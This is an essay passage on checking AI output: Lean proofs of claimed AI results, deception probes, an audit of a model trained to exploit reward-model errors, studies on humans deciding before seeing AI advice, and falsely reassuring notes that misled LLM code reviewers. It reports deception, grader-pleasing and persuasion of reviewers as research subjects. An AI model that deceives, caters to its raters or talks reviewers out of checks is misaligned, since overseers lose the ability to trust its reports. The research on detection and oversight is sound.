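The formulas for the determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs, for grids of any size. Efficient methods exist for computing the determinant of a large grid, but the proof shows that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. For an n × n grid, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(k × (log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant k, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that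 OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version of the proof has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. Readers can trust that the steps are valid without finding the accompanying 70-page paper convincing. The same is true of OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned how many edges a route between two corners of a many-dimensional shape may need. Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher, wrote about that result in the same month.

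Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not mean what people think it means. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd. If the formal version also requires the prime to equal 4, no number meets the conditions, because 4 isn't prime. Lean still accepts the proof, and a reader who sees only the theorem's name, "primes_are_odd", would be misled about what was proved.

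People therefore have to check that the formal definitions in a result such as VP ≠ VNP match the ones mathematicians intended, which is a much smaller job than following the whole proof. They also have to look for added axioms, which are statements the proof assumes without proving. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, wrote that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The Lean project's leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way, with careful review of new problems and automatic checking of solutions. But if an AI system writes the formal statement and also explains why it is faithful, a reader who relies on the explanation is open to persuasion again.

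Formalising even obvious claims can be difficult. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of proving that a computer can quickly combine strings of 0s and 1s using a few simple operations. On paper, nobody bothers to argue this, but proving it in Lean from the definition of a computer is very complicated. This obstacle is shrinking quickly. By the time the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area, and the post suggests that readers might now ignore its complaint.

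Ordinary review faces another obstacle that better software may not remove. "This reply does not mislead the patient" has no agreed formal version. A company could formalise one small part of the warfarin review as a rule that no reply may recommend a drug listed as a serious risk when combined with something the patient takes. A program can enforce that rule however friendly the reply is. People still have to vouch for the drug table, the patient's list of medicines and the software that finds recommendations in ordinary prose. A reply could obey the rule and still mislead, for example by telling a patient on warfarin that unusual bruising is nothing to worry about.

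### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers evidence that doesn't depend on how a reply reads. Researchers can train a probe on a model's internal activity during honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to new answers.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on more realistic behaviour, such as a Llama model concealing insider trading. When they set a probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. But if deception were rare, most of the replies it flagged would be honest. If 100 out of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would flag at most 99 of those and about 1,000 honest ones. A reviewer would have to investigate the flagged replies, and if she did so by reading them, the deceptive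 ones could still mislead her.

A probe also depends on the judgment of whoever labelled its training examples, and it may miss kinds of deception that differ from those examples, as the probe in Wen's experiment did. Sycophancy could be just as hard to detect if a model that agrees with a user shows no internal sign of lying.

A 2025 Anthropic experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to the problem of models that cater to their raters. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and separating its internal activity into features people can try to interpret. The experiment shows that investigators can sometimes uncover a general tendency to please graders. But people had to interpret the findings,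 and the researchers could confirm the answer only because they had created the problem themselves.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

When a person has to judge, an organisation can at least have her do so before the AI's answer influences her. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI system identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: deciding before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking to see it.

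When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those who used one of the three other designs. Those three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

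Later experiments directly tested the order of human judgment and AI advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge three defendants from witness statements, with an AI assessment that was wrong in the third case. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see its assessment before giving their own and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested trainee teachers in China on 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice.

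| Correct answers | Saw the AI's advice first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Agudo, wrong advice: own verdict | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Agudo, wrong advice: verdict when confirming or changing the AI's | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Agudo, right advice: own verdict correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Yan, misleading advice: final answer | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Yan, good advice: final answer | 66.2% | 65.2% |

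In Agudo's experiment, people who decided before seeing wrong advice did much better than those who saw it first, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the advice. An organisation should therefore keep the first verdict instead of letting the second overwrite it. But it shouldn't rely on the first verdict alone, since people who had seen correct advice were far more accurate than those who hadn't. It could send any case where the two verdicts differ to someone who looks at the evidence afresh.

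Yan's participants kept more of the benefit in their final answers. Those who decided first copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the others. If the differences in accuracy held elsewhere, deciding first would help overall whenever the AI was wrong more than about 6% of the time. That threshold is uncertain because the small loss with good advice could be due to chance or larger than it appeared. The order may matter less when the AI is usually right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

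Deciding before seeing the adviser's reply requires a reviewer who can answer the question herself, which rules out many of the tasks people most want AI for. It also can't correct a false belief she already holds, and if the adviser agrees with her, she may take that as confirmation.

### Keeping the conversation away from the decision

The consultants who challenged GPT-4 gave it a chance to argue back. Checking a claim against another source removes that chance, and an experiment with AI reviewers suggests doing this for claims that a safeguard is present. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, alongside notes supposedly from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely reported a necessary safeguard as present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a safeguard as missing never significantly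 lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

Telling models to treat the notes as unverified claims seemed to help at first but failed on new examples. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. If people behave similarly, the reviewer of the warfarin reply should be most careful with its reassurance that the warnings concern only long-term use, since she would probably have checked an alarming claim against the drug table anyway.

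An organisation can go further by separating the person who talks to the system from the person who decides. One employee questions the adviser and fills in a form with the patient's medicines, the recommended drug and a source for each medical claim. Her colleague checks the sources and decides without reading the conversation. This is a milder version of the low-bandwidth overseer, because the form keeps the adviser's friendly tone from reaching the colleague. But the first employee can still leave out a fact that the adviser convinced her was unimportant. The form's designer may also have omitted a field for an important fact, which would affect every decision made with the form.

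Procedures like these can influence how much people defer to machines, but they can also make people trust machines too little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how two American military services managed automated weapons. The Army's procedures for its Patriot missile system favoured the machine's judgment, while the Navy's procedures for its AEGIS combat system favoured the human's. Both approaches led to harm, in the Navy's case through a bias against the automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.
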